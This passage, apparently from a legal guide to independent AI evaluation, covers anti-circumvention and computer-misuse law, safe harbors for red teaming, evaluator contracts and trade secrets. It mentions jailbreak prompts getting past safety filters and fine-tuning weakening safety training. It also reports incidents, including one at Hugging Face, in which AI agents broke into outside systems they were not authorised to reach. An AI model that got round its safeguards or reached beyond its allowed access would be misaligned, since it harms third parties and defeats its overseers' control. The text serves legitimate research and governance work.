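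The Librarian denied the petition in October 2024. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register accepted that the research was important and probably did not infringe copyright, but found that the petition's supporters had not shown that section 1201 was the obstacle. Developers could enforce their terms and close accounts even with an exemption. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that the office's general counsel later said the denial was not a judgment on the merits of the research.

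The Register also found that the methods researchers had described did not appear to be circumvention. Hacking through a login system, a classic access control, could violate section 1201. But someone who opens a new account after a suspension logs in with valid credentials, and most federal district courts have held that using valid credentials, even without permission, is not circumvention.

A rate limit caps how many requests a user can send in a given time. The Register reasoned that this does not control access under section 1201, because users only have to limit their requests, not enter anything. A script that slows down when it reaches the limit is closer to complying with it than evading it, and OpenAI's documentation shows how to write one. Spreading requests across several internet addresses did not appear to be circumvention either, though the Register had little evidence on this.

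The same reasoning applied to safeguards such as filters, hidden instructions and safety training. None of them requires a key or password, and the Register noted that a "near infinite variety of prompts" gets past the filters. A jailbreak prompt may defeat the purpose of a safeguard, but the system seems to process it like any other prompt. Supporters had also mentioned fine-tuning, or further training on new data. Because harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safety training, the Register doubted that safety training was an effective access control.

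The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law concludes that researchers threatened with a section 1201 lawsuit over these methods may have grounds to dismiss the threat as bogus. That seems right, within limits. A court can find the Register's reasoning persuasive but does not have to follow it. Her findings concern online services and the evidence she had, and she said she was not approving the conduct. They do not help someone who breaks encryption to reach a model's files, and neither does the existing exemption if that person's purpose is not security.

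The next round is under way, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The exemption for security research should therefore continue until October 2030. The office has sorted the petitions for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, and supporters' evidence is due on December 7, 2026.

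### The UK Computer Misuse Act

Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer to gain access to a program or data while knowing that the access is unauthorized. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Access is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control that kind of access and does not have consent from someone who is. In 1999, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled on a case in which an American Express employee had looked at customer accounts outside her assigned work. It held that permission to see some data does not extend to other data of the same kind.

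A jailbreak therefore raises the question of what kind of access the developer agreed to, and the answer is uncertain. The developer could argue that it agreed only to uses that its terms allow. The researcher could answer that she used the same program as every other customer and changed only the wording of her prompts. The terms she accepted could help a prosecutor show that she knew she lacked permission, and a suspension notice would help even more.

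The volume of requests can matter too. Section 3 covers unauthorized acts that are meant to impair a computer's operation or that recklessly risk impairing it, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. In 2006, the High Court considered the case of a former employee accused of sending about five million emails to his old company. It held that the owner of an email server does not consent to messages meant to overwhelm it. Sending 5,000 prompts at an ordinary pace is very different from trying to overwhelm a server.

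The Act can apply if either the researcher or the computer is in the UK, so the Ohio researcher should find out where the developer's servers are. Parliament passed the Act without a defense for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding one for people who find security vulnerabilities, but it might not cover a test for bias.

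### The proposal for legal and technical safe harbors

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers voluntarily protect good-faith research. They adapted an earlier proposal for research on social media. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Several of these companies offered some legal protection to people looking for conventional security holes, but none comprehensively protected AI research by outsiders. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether someone had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the paper, though the authors still found its scope unclear. They found an appeals process for suspended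 accounts only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

They also reported that the uncertainty led some researchers to delay projects, choose milder subjects or share their findings only with close contacts. Personal connections at a company seemed to improve the chances of getting access. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. As the authors acknowledge, it leaves out people who gave up on such research, so it cannot show how much research the rules prevented.

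Under the proposed legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It would treat their work as authorized under the CFAA, give up claims under section 1201, and waive any conflicting terms of service. The technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith research, have independent reviewers assess access requests, and offer an appeal after a suspension. Researchers need both because a developer that promised not to sue could still close their accounts.

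The legal promise would cover civil claims by the developer but would not rule out criminal prosecution. It could still help indirectly against prosecution, because a researcher with the owner's authorization is not accessing the computer "without authorization", though it would not make illegal content legal.

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, is long established in software security and gives a company time to fix a flaw before the public learns of it. Coordination is harder for AI because the same jailbreak can work on several developers' models. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre, Appel, et al., 2025) warns that many researchers report a flaw to one developer or to nobody. It proposes a standard report form, rewards for finding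 flaws, and a coordination center that would pass each report to every affected company.

### What researchers can get now

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly run their own programs, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI selects outside red teamers through an application process and assigns their work, which sometimes takes only five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply separately to a program on safety and misuse. OpenAI also invites anyone to report security flaws in good faith and runs a bug bounty.

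Anthropic's disclosure policy covers testing done solely to find a reportable vulnerability, and researchers may do only the minimum needed to prove that it exists. That limit fits poorly with research on bias, where one bad answer proves little and a researcher may need thousands of prompts to measure a pattern.

HackerOne launched a safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. Companies that use its platform can adopt it, promising not to take legal action over good-faith testing of unintended outputs and ways around safeguards. HackerOne says a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, or withdraw the protection afterwards. These terms address the complaint about Meta's and Anthropic's policies in 2024. But each company has to opt in, whereas HackerOne's safe harbor for ordinary security research is on by default for new programs. Adopting the AI version does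 not add products to a company's program, so researchers still have to check that the program includes the chatbot they want to test.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closest to combining the two safe harbors. Its signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent outside evaluators for their testing or for publishing the results. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. The promise comes with the free access that signatories give to evaluators who meet their published criteria, so a researcher who only opened an account probably cannot rely on it.

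US states have not filled the gap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) supported safe harbors for outside evaluators, but California's SB 53, passed that year, does not include one. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 review by Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security research, covered ten frontier-AI measures in seven states. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None created an offense for researchers, and none contained a safe harbor. Disclose.io suspects that duties to limit the risk of cyberattacks will give developers another reason to block ambiguous requests. Connecticut's law limits "cyberattack" to access that is unauthorized or exceeds authorization, so an authorized test does not count, but the law does not stop a developer from treating such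 a test as misuse.

### Whether a safe harbor would shelter misuse

Longpre and colleagues argue that the protection would depend on what people do, so an attacker could not get it just by claiming to be a researcher. Someone who uses a jailbreak to write malware and attacks a hospital would break the law and the conditions, and would have no protection. Someone who copies other users' data or never reports the flaw would also have no protection. In a summary published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they stress that researchers would have to be able to justify their actions in court afterwards.

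This is a good answer for the legal safe harbor. A promise not to sue people who follow the rules gives little to those who break them, and a serious criminal is unlikely to worry much about a contract claim. However, an attacker could report a minor flaw as cover and keep a serious one secret. The developer could still sue over the hidden flaw, but it might not find out about it until someone had used it.

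The objection is more serious for the technical safe harbor. A developer has to decide whether to block an account as prompts arrive, when a researcher and an attacker may look identical. If a model gives a user detailed instructions for making a pathogen, judging the user's conduct months later does not undo the disclosure.

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with this. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse through their access keys, or developers could let researchers appeal after a suspension. An appeal seems adequate for a test of housing advice. For biological weapons or serious cyberattacks, approval in advance is safer, even though it excludes some capable people without an institution behind them.

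### Systems that belong to someone else

A developer can authorize access only to computers whose access it controls. Suppose the researcher next tests the chatbot as an agent and tells it to collect listings from a real rental website. The site blocks automated visitors, and the agent finds a way around the block. The developer's safe harbor does not help her, because the website's owner never authorized the access.

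In *Power Ventures*, Facebook users had given the defendant company permission to use their accounts, but that permission did not override Facebook's refusal. The UK's Computer Misuse Act likewise requires consent from someone entitled to control the access. If the agent chose the website without the researcher's knowledge, her criminal liability also depends on what she intended or knew. Companies that adopt HackerOne's safe harbor promise to support researchers if third parties pursue them over authorized research. This promise may help show that she acted in good faith, but it does not replace the website owner's permission.

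### A decision sequence for the researcher's lawyer

The researcher's lawyer can work through these questions before the test begins:

1. **Can the test use a model that the researcher can download?** If so, she can run it on her own computer, with no account to lose and no access to the developer's systems. The model's license still applies.
2. **Whose computers will the test reach?** If any of them belong to someone other than the researcher or the developer, she needs the owner's permission or should replace them with a simulation.
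3. **Do the terms of service or usage policy prohibit the test?** The lawyer should keep dated copies of both. If they allow the test, she can go ahead within their limits.
4. **If they prohibit it, does a safe harbor cover this subject and this product?** The lawyer should check whether it extends beyond security flaws, whether it protects the account as well as ruling out a lawsuit, and who decides what counts as good faith. If it falls short, she should ask the developer for written permission or apply to its research program.
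5. **Does the work count as security research under the Justice Department's policy?** If not, she cannot rely on that protection, though the department's position on terms of service may still help.
6. **Which methods will she use?** Reworded prompts and a script that respects rate limits carry relatively little risk under US hacking law. She should not break into accounts or decrypt files, and she should stop if the chatbot reveals another person's data.
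7. **Is she, or any computer involved, in the UK?** If so, she should get express consent for the test, because the Computer Misuse Act leaves more doubt about jailbreaks.
8. **What will she do if the developer suspends her account?** The safest course is to treat the suspension as a withdrawal of permission, stop testing and appeal. She should not open a second account until the developer agrees in writing.
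9. **Who will receive her findings, and when?** A plan written in advance for reporting the flaw to each affected developer is useful evidence of good faith, and some safe harbors require prompt reporting.

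## Writing the agreement between developer and evaluator

An evaluator can negotiate its agreement with the developer, unlike an independent researcher, who accepts the terms of service. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, often describes the main terms of its agreements in its reports.

The developer mostly wants to protect its secrets and its release date. The evaluator wants evidence that can support a conclusion, permission to publish that conclusion, and terms that won't bankrupt it if someone sues.

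### Scope and model version

The scope clause lists the questions the evaluator will try to answer and the systems it may use. A developer usually prefers a short, closed list, while an evaluator wants the freedom to investigate unexpected evidence.

METR's agreement with OpenAI limited its investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the two agreed on the questions on July 29, and OpenAI chose the period under review, June 26 to July 13. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. METR was free to publish these limits, so readers can tell that its silence about the safeguards is not an endorsement.

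A workable compromise is to fix the questions at the start but let the evaluator propose more during the work. The developer would have to answer each proposal within, say, two business days, and the evaluator could publish any refusal.

The clause should also list the networks and accounts that agents may attack. No wording could have authorized the break-in on day 9 of the invented example, because the server belonged to an outside company.

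The parties also have to agree on which version of the model to test, because developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer apply to the released product. The contract can name a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model, and require the developer to disclose later changes. The evaluator could then repeat an agreed set of tests on the final version.

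### Access levels

A contract might promise the evaluator "appropriate" access, the word used in the EU's Code of Practice. To make such promises more precise, Charnock and colleagues proposed a taxonomy in January 2026. It separates how deeply an evaluator can examine the model, how much the developer tells it, and how long it has. They combine these into three access levels (AL):

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time | Suggested use |
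|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts, read the answers and reasoning, try earlier and helpful-only versions, switch filters off | The model's standing instructions, an outline of its training data, brief statements about internal tests, details of its safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or models with low systemic risk |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also train the model further, change how it selects words, and see the probability it gives to each possible next word | Also the methods behind internal tests and more of the model's settings | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
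| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and change the model's internal calculations and test its filters directly | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, plus full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Major jumps in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

The Code allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues match their three levels to these standards. Their interpretation does not bind the European Commission. They consider AL2 achievable for developers today. As far as they could tell from public information, outsiders have not yet done white-box testing of a closed model.

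Developers have reason to resist giving evaluators deeper access. An evaluator that sees a model's word probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design, and a leak of the evaluator's findings about the filters could help attackers. As a compromise, the developer can give deeper access through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers, or have the evaluator work on the developer's premises.

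Vague wording in the agreement can weaken the evaluator's conclusions. Suppose the contract promises only "reasonable access", and the developer provides the public version of the model, with filters on, and allows 300 attempts at a task. The model fails every time. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below roughly 1% under those conditions. But a success rate of 0.1% is also consistent with this result, and at that rate an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would expect to succeed 10 times.

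With the filters on, the evaluator also cannot report that the model is incapable of the task, only that it did not see the model complete it. For some tasks, the probabilities the model assigns to words would give a better estimate than repeated attempts.

Limited information creates a similar problem. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI assured it that the company had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR relied on these assurances without verifying them, so its conclusions were conditional on their being true. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an earlier "assurance checklist" for GPT-5 and states that OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence in its measurements.

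A contract can turn such assurances into warranties, which are promises that the statements are true. In US states and in England, an evaluator can claim damages for a broken warranty, but a false assurance may cost the evaluator little money. It would probably gain more from a right to correct its published report.

The parties can put the rest of the access terms in an annex that lists each model version, the state of its safeguards, the available reasoning and documents, and the rate limits. Rate limits matter when the evaluator has a lot to analyze. At OpenAI, METR used AI agents to read transcripts and began with a limit of 40 million tokens per minute. OpenAI raised the limit to 180 million and then to 400 million at METR's request. OpenAI also had to switch off cybersecurity filters that were interfering with the analysis.

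### Time and access to staff

Long evaluations can delay a release, so developers often offer less than the Code's 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. This criticism would also apply to the three-week test in the invented example.

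A few extra days on site can add a lot to an evaluation, as they did for METR at OpenAI. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and on the last visit OpenAI gave them an overlapping set of 1,196. METR says it significantly expanded and revised its report as a result.

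Anthropic has agreed to a longer investigation by METR of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the parties can extend it by mutual agreement. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but METR cannot extend the agreement on its own.

For firmer protection, an evaluator can ask that the testing period start only once its access works and be extended by a day for each day the developer is late with data. If the release date cannot move, the evaluator can deliver brief findings before release and a full report later.

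An evaluator will also want to question the people who built or tested the model. Employees usually owe their employer a duty of confidentiality, so they need its permission to speak freely. Anthropic's agreement allows employees to share confidential information with METR, and METR can also read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR spoke in some depth with nine researchers at OpenAI.

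Interviews take up staff time, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation. That is reasonable if the coordinator does not sit in on interviews or approve the answers. The evaluator should get written confirmation of any answer its conclusions depend on.

### Security duties

A developer will want strict security from anyone who handles its unreleased model. A small evaluator wants requirements it can afford to meet, and it may have to refuse inspections that would expose other clients' secrets.

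*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) offers a way to scale these duties. The paper comes from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, and was supported by Google. It draws on workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists, and rates how much each kind of access adds to risks such as theft or tampering. The ability to change a model's internals carries the greatest risk. Sending prompts is among the least risky, but someone could still use the answers to train an imitation.

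Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open too long increase the risk at every level. An agreement should therefore give each tester an individual account that expires automatically and allows only the access that person needs. For AL1 work, these accounts and a log of who used each one may be enough. For AL3, the developer could reasonably insist that testers use its own premises and equipment.

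The agreement should also require the evaluator to report a suspected security breach within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, because attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

The clause must also assign responsibility for keeping agents inside the test environment. Anthropic now sets requirements for partners that run its unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. If a contract requires only "industry-standard security", the parties may dispute whether that included checking that the internet connection was off.

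### Payment

Developers often want to pay when they receive satisfactory work, but an evaluator needs to know that it will be paid even if its findings are unwelcome. In the invented example, the developer could pay $200,000 at the start and $200,000 when it receives a report that covers the agreed questions, whatever the answers are. The agreement should rule out bonuses for favorable results and let the evaluator disclose the fee.

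METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR avoids the problem by refusing compensation for its evaluations. Donors fund most of its work, and it does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But it uses large amounts of free computing from developers, including about $400,000 in credits during its six days at OpenAI. An evaluator that could not work without such credits still depends on the developer, even though credits spent on the investigation are not income. Few commercial evaluators could follow METR in working for free.

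### Publication and redaction

A developer that reveals secrets to an evaluator will want to read the report before anyone else. The contract has to specify whether the developer may only remove confidential details or may also block conclusions it dislikes.

METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

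An informal understanding about the limits on the developer's review gives the evaluator weak protection. Many contracts state that the written text is the entire agreement, and a court in England or a US state might then give the understanding little weight. The evaluator should get those limits written into the contract.

METR has worked under several different arrangements:

| METR's work | Access | Developer's control over the public report |
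|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | The model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to the assurance checklist | Review before publication, with redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | The most capable internal models of four developers, and non-public information about their use | Approval of non-public evidence, but not of conclusions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, 2026 | The final model and a "railfree" version, with full reasoning | Approval, including a right to block conclusions based on non-public information |
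| Investigation at OpenAI, 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers, but no use of the main model involved | Redaction of any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Investigation at Anthropic, agreed in 2026 | Transcripts from outside the incident period and employees who may share confidential information | Not among the terms Anthropic announced |

For GPT-5, OpenAI redacted details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato, a METR employee, wrote that these redactions did not affect the report's conclusions or tone.

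The Frontier Risk Report had the most favorable publication terms for METR. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and involved access to each company's most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026). Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, says that METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report about all four. The companies had the right to approve the release of non-public evidence, according to METR's posts in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Meyers's *A CEO Perspective on METR’s Frontier AI Risk Findings* says that none of them had the right to approve the conclusions. Separate private reports let an evaluator give each developer the full evidence without exposing that developer's secrets to competitors.

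In its work with OpenAI, METR could state at the top of its report whether the redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions. Other evaluators could do the same to warn readers of a significant gap without revealing what was redacted.

A balanced clause might give the developer 10 business days to propose redactions, but only to protect trade secrets, security or personal data. If the developer did not reply in time, the evaluator could publish. A neutral expert could settle disputes quickly. The evaluator could always state that a redaction had affected its conclusions.

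### The dispute over independence

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong argued under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* that nobody should regard METR's report on OpenAI as truly independent. The commenter praised the investigators but pointed out that they depended on OpenAI's goodwill for free computing and access to future incidents. In the commenter's view, OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny.

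METR's own report gives this criticism some support. The investigators acknowledge that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They say they stand by their conclusions.

An evaluator might accept restrictive terms because the alternative may be no outside investigation at all. No US law required OpenAI to admit METR, and OpenAI gave the investigators more time and data than it had first planned. METR also argues that developers will share more technical detail if they can trust evaluators to keep it confidential. METR does not present such work as formal oversight, and in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, it tells the public not to rely on the work as such.

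METR was probably right to accept. It could describe the limits of its work openly, and its findings about the agents' behavior rest on transcripts that outsiders would not otherwise have seen. The criticism is strongest about OpenAI's control over what METR could investigate, because even careful work within that scope cannot show whether OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes were adequate. The Frontier Risk Report also shows that OpenAI can accept an agreement that leaves the conclusions to the evaluator.

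Common standards could make it easier for evaluators to refuse bad terms. AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The standard calls for evaluators to have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing, and relevant information such as internal test results and known vulnerabilities. If a contract incorporates the standard, its requirements bind both parties and leave them less to negotiate. A developer could still choose a more compliant evaluator next time, but a contract covering several models would reduce the pressure this puts on the evaluator.

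### Ownership of test materials

A developer that pays for an evaluation may expect to own everything that comes out of it, but the evaluator needs to reuse its test questions and software for other clients and to keep the questions out of training data.

In both the United States and England, an evaluator that is an independent contractor normally owns the copyright in what it writes, and the developer needs a signed written transfer to acquire it. US law also lets the parties agree in a signed document that certain commissioned works, including "a test" and "answer material for a test", are "made for hire", in which case the commissioning party owns them from the start. Congress passed this rule in 1976, long before AI evaluations existed, but a developer could argue that it covers them. An evaluator should therefore check a developer's standard terms for the phrase "made for hire".

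In the usual compromise, each side keeps the rights to what it brought and gets a license to use what it needs from the other. The evaluator would keep its questions and software, and the developer could use the report and results to improve its safeguards. The contract should bar the developer from training models on the questions or logging them beyond what security requires. It should also let the evaluator keep enough of the transcripts to defend its findings.

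### Indemnity, liability cap and insurance

An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover specified losses or claims that fall on the other party. Developers often expect suppliers to indemnify them against claims arising from the supplier's work. An evaluator can reply that it is testing a potentially dangerous product at the developer's request, and that a 12-person firm could not keep such a promise after a major accident.

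The parties can divide the risk according to who controlled it. The evaluator would cover claims that arise because it failed to take the agreed precautions, and the developer would cover all other claims from outsiders. If the agreement indemnifies the evaluator for "testing within the agreed scope", the developer could argue that it owes nothing for day 9, because the company's server was outside that scope. The evaluator should therefore ask for an indemnity that applies whether or not the agent stays within scope.

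A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. An evaluator will often propose a cap equal to its fee, but a developer will object that a stolen model could be worth far more than a $400,000 fee. They could cap liability at the fee for ordinary breaches, set a higher cap at the evaluator's insurance limit for security or containment failures, and leave liability for deliberate wrongdoing uncapped.

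Courts do not enforce every cap. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 generally requires a cap on a business's liability for negligence to be reasonable, and it forbids any cap on liability for death or injury caused by negligence. If the cap is a fixed sum, the court must consider the business's resources and whether it could have obtained insurance. In California, section 1668 of the Civil Code prevents parties from using a contract to escape liability for willful injury. The California Supreme Court held in 2025 that this also rules out caps on damages for such injury.

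The insurance clause requires the evaluator to hold a policy with a minimum amount of coverage. A developer wants a high limit and proof of coverage, but a small evaluator may struggle to afford the premium. The developer could pay the extra cost of insuring the project. Before the test, the evaluator should ask its insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers harm by an AI agent to someone else's computers. Otherwise, the insurer might deny a claim under an exclusion for AI or for intentional acts. The intentional-acts exclusion might apply because the evaluator told the agent to break into computers, even if it never meant the agent to reach the ones that were harmed.

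### Who pays for a $3 million loss

Suppose the break-in on day 9 causes the outside company and its customers $3 million in losses. The contract caps each party's liability to the other at the $400,000 fee, and the evaluator has $2 million of insurance. The calculation also needs some assumptions:

- A court holds the developer and the evaluator each liable for the full $3 million. The claimants can collect from either, but only once.
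- The evaluator has $500,000 of its own money, and the developer can pay any amount.
- The policy covers the whole incident, including money the evaluator owes under an indemnity. It has no deductible, and no earlier claim has used up any of the limit.
- Legal costs are zero.
- The developer and the evaluator can claim from each other only under the indemnity, and the contract excludes the indemnity from the cap.

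The final cost then depends on the indemnity:

| Indemnity | Insurer | Evaluator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator covers the developer for all outside claims | $2 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| The developer covers the evaluator for all outside claims | $0 | $0 | $3 million |
| The evaluator covers claims caused by its own failures, up to $2 million, and the developer covers the rest; here the evaluator failed to check the internet connection | $2 million | $0 | $1 million |

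If the evaluator indemnifies the developer, it owes the full $3 million but can raise only $2.5 million. It goes bankrupt, and the developer bears the remaining $500,000. If the court had held only the evaluator liable, the company and its customers would bear that $500,000.

If the developer indemnifies the evaluator, the insurer may still have to pay $2 million first. In US states and England, an insurer that has paid a claim can generally use its customer's rights to recover the money from someone else, so it could reclaim the $2 million from the developer. Before the test, a developer that wants the insurance to bear part of the loss can ask the insurer to waive this right, which would reduce the developer's cost to $1 million.

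The third indemnity seems the fairest for the invented example. The evaluator stays solvent but still has a reason to be careful, because a large claim would make its insurance more expensive or harder to get. If the evaluator had taken every agreed precaution, the developer would bear the whole $3 million, as under the second indemnity.

The result changes if the parties forget to exclude the indemnity from the $400,000 cap. Suppose the evaluator has indemnified the developer and the company collects the full $3 million from the developer. The developer can recover only $400,000, which the evaluator's insurer pays, and bears $2.6 million itself. But if the company pursues the evaluator first, it can collect the $2 million of insurance and the evaluator's $500,000 before seeking the rest from the developer.

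The cap cannot stop the company from doing this, because the company never agreed to the cap and its claim does not depend on the contract. The evaluator therefore cannot limit its payment to $400,000.

A cap can also defeat an indemnity meant to protect the evaluator. If the developer's indemnity is capped at $400,000, an evaluator facing the full $3 million claim has only $2.4 million to meet it, including $2 million of insurance. The remaining $600,000 is more than the evaluator owns.

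All these figures depend heavily on the insurance. In many US professional liability policies, legal costs count toward the limit, so spending $600,000 on lawyers would leave only $1.4 million for the claim. If the insurer refused to pay at all, the third indemnity would leave the evaluator owing $2 million that it does not have. The evaluator can avoid this by limiting its share to what the insurer actually pays. The developer would then carry the risk of a refusal and should insist on reading the policy before signing.

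### Termination

A developer will want the right to end the test at any time, especially if an agent escapes. An evaluator will fear that the developer will use this right to hide a bad result. Either party should be able to stop the agents immediately for safety or security reasons, but ending the contract for any other reason should require notice and payment for work already done. If the developer ended the hypothetical test on day 12 of 21 without any breach by the evaluator, it would owe about $229,000, prorated by day.

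The clauses on publication, confidentiality and indemnity should continue after termination. Otherwise, a developer could cancel the contract on the day it learned of the break-in and claim that the evaluator had lost its right to publish and its protection against the company's lawsuit. The evaluator's insurance should continue too, because many professional policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, and the company might not sue until a year or two after the test.

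## Protecting trade secrets and personal data

Even with a good contract, an outside evaluation gives the developer and the evaluator access to each other's secrets, which trade-secret law protects. It can also expose information about people who never agreed to take part, and data protection law covers that information.

### What each side keeps secret

A developer's most valuable secret is usually the model's weights, because anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it. Developers also protect unreleased features, training methods and the details of their safeguards. Many hide the model's full written reasoning because competitors could train their own models to imitate it, but an evaluator testing for deception may need to read that reasoning.

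The evaluator mainly protects its test questions. If the developer logs them and later trains on the logs, the model can answer from memory. Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model can solve 40% of them unaided. If the model has memorized the answers to 50 questions and solves 40% of the other 150, it scores 110 out of 200, or 55%, and the evaluator would report an improvement even though the model's ability to solve new questions hasn't changed.

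Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators may also need to hide their methods and scoring. They compare the problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software recognized an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it controls the model and usually knows when a test is happening.

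A developer wants to check that the evaluator stays within the agreed limits. If it does so by reading the evaluator's prompts, it also sees the test questions, which it rarely needs to read.

Some secrecy makes tests worse. After one early outside evaluation, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluator find more worrying behavior if it had known more about the evaluator's approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that developers can provide much of this help by giving evaluators more information about the model. That seems right, unless the problem is in a test the developer has never seen.

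### What makes information a trade secret

Under both US and EU law, information is a trade secret only if it is valuable because it is secret and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), the value can be actual or potential, but it must come from the fact that other people who could profit from the information don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

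The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) similarly requires that the information not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026) explains that the directive gave the EU its first common definition of a trade secret.

Unpublished weights should easily meet both definitions. Test questions probably do too, although a nonprofit evaluator that works for free may have to show that its questions have commercial value, which it could do by pointing to what another evaluator would pay for them.

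Disclosing a trade secret without adequate confidentiality terms can destroy its legal protection, because it suggests that the owner did not take reasonable measures to keep it secret and may leave the recipient with no duty to do so. US law treats a recipient's disclosure as misappropriation if, for example, the recipient learned the secret in circumstances that created such a duty. A court can infer a duty from the circumstances, but a signed agreement is much easier to prove.

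A signed confidentiality agreement may not protect a trade secret if the owner does not follow its terms. In *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), a US federal appeals court held that an owner had lost trade-secret protection for some information because it had not confirmed its oral disclosures in writing within 20 days, as the agreement required. Under a similar agreement, a developer could lose protection if an engineer described an unreleased feature on a call with an evaluator and nobody confirmed it in writing. Time limits are also risky, because some US courts have held that protection ended when the recipient's duty of confidentiality expired. The duty should last for as long as the information remains a trade secret.

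Measures to protect a trade secret can count as reasonable even if they fail. Winston & Strawn, a law firm, describes a European case in which a court protected information despite a security breach. In US criminal cases, prosecutors do not have to prove that the owner never disclosed the secret, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*. UK AISI limits each testing exercise to a named list of staff and gives both the developer and the exercise code names. An evaluator could cite precautions like these as evidence that it took reasonable measures.

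The size of a leak also affects whether a model remains a trade secret. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* describes reports that a private online group used an unreleased model through a contractor's system. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the activity went further. Use by a handful of people does not make a model's weights generally known. By contrast, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network, as Hurel and colleagues recount. Once anyone can download the weights, they are no longer secret, although the developer may still have a claim against the person who leaked them.

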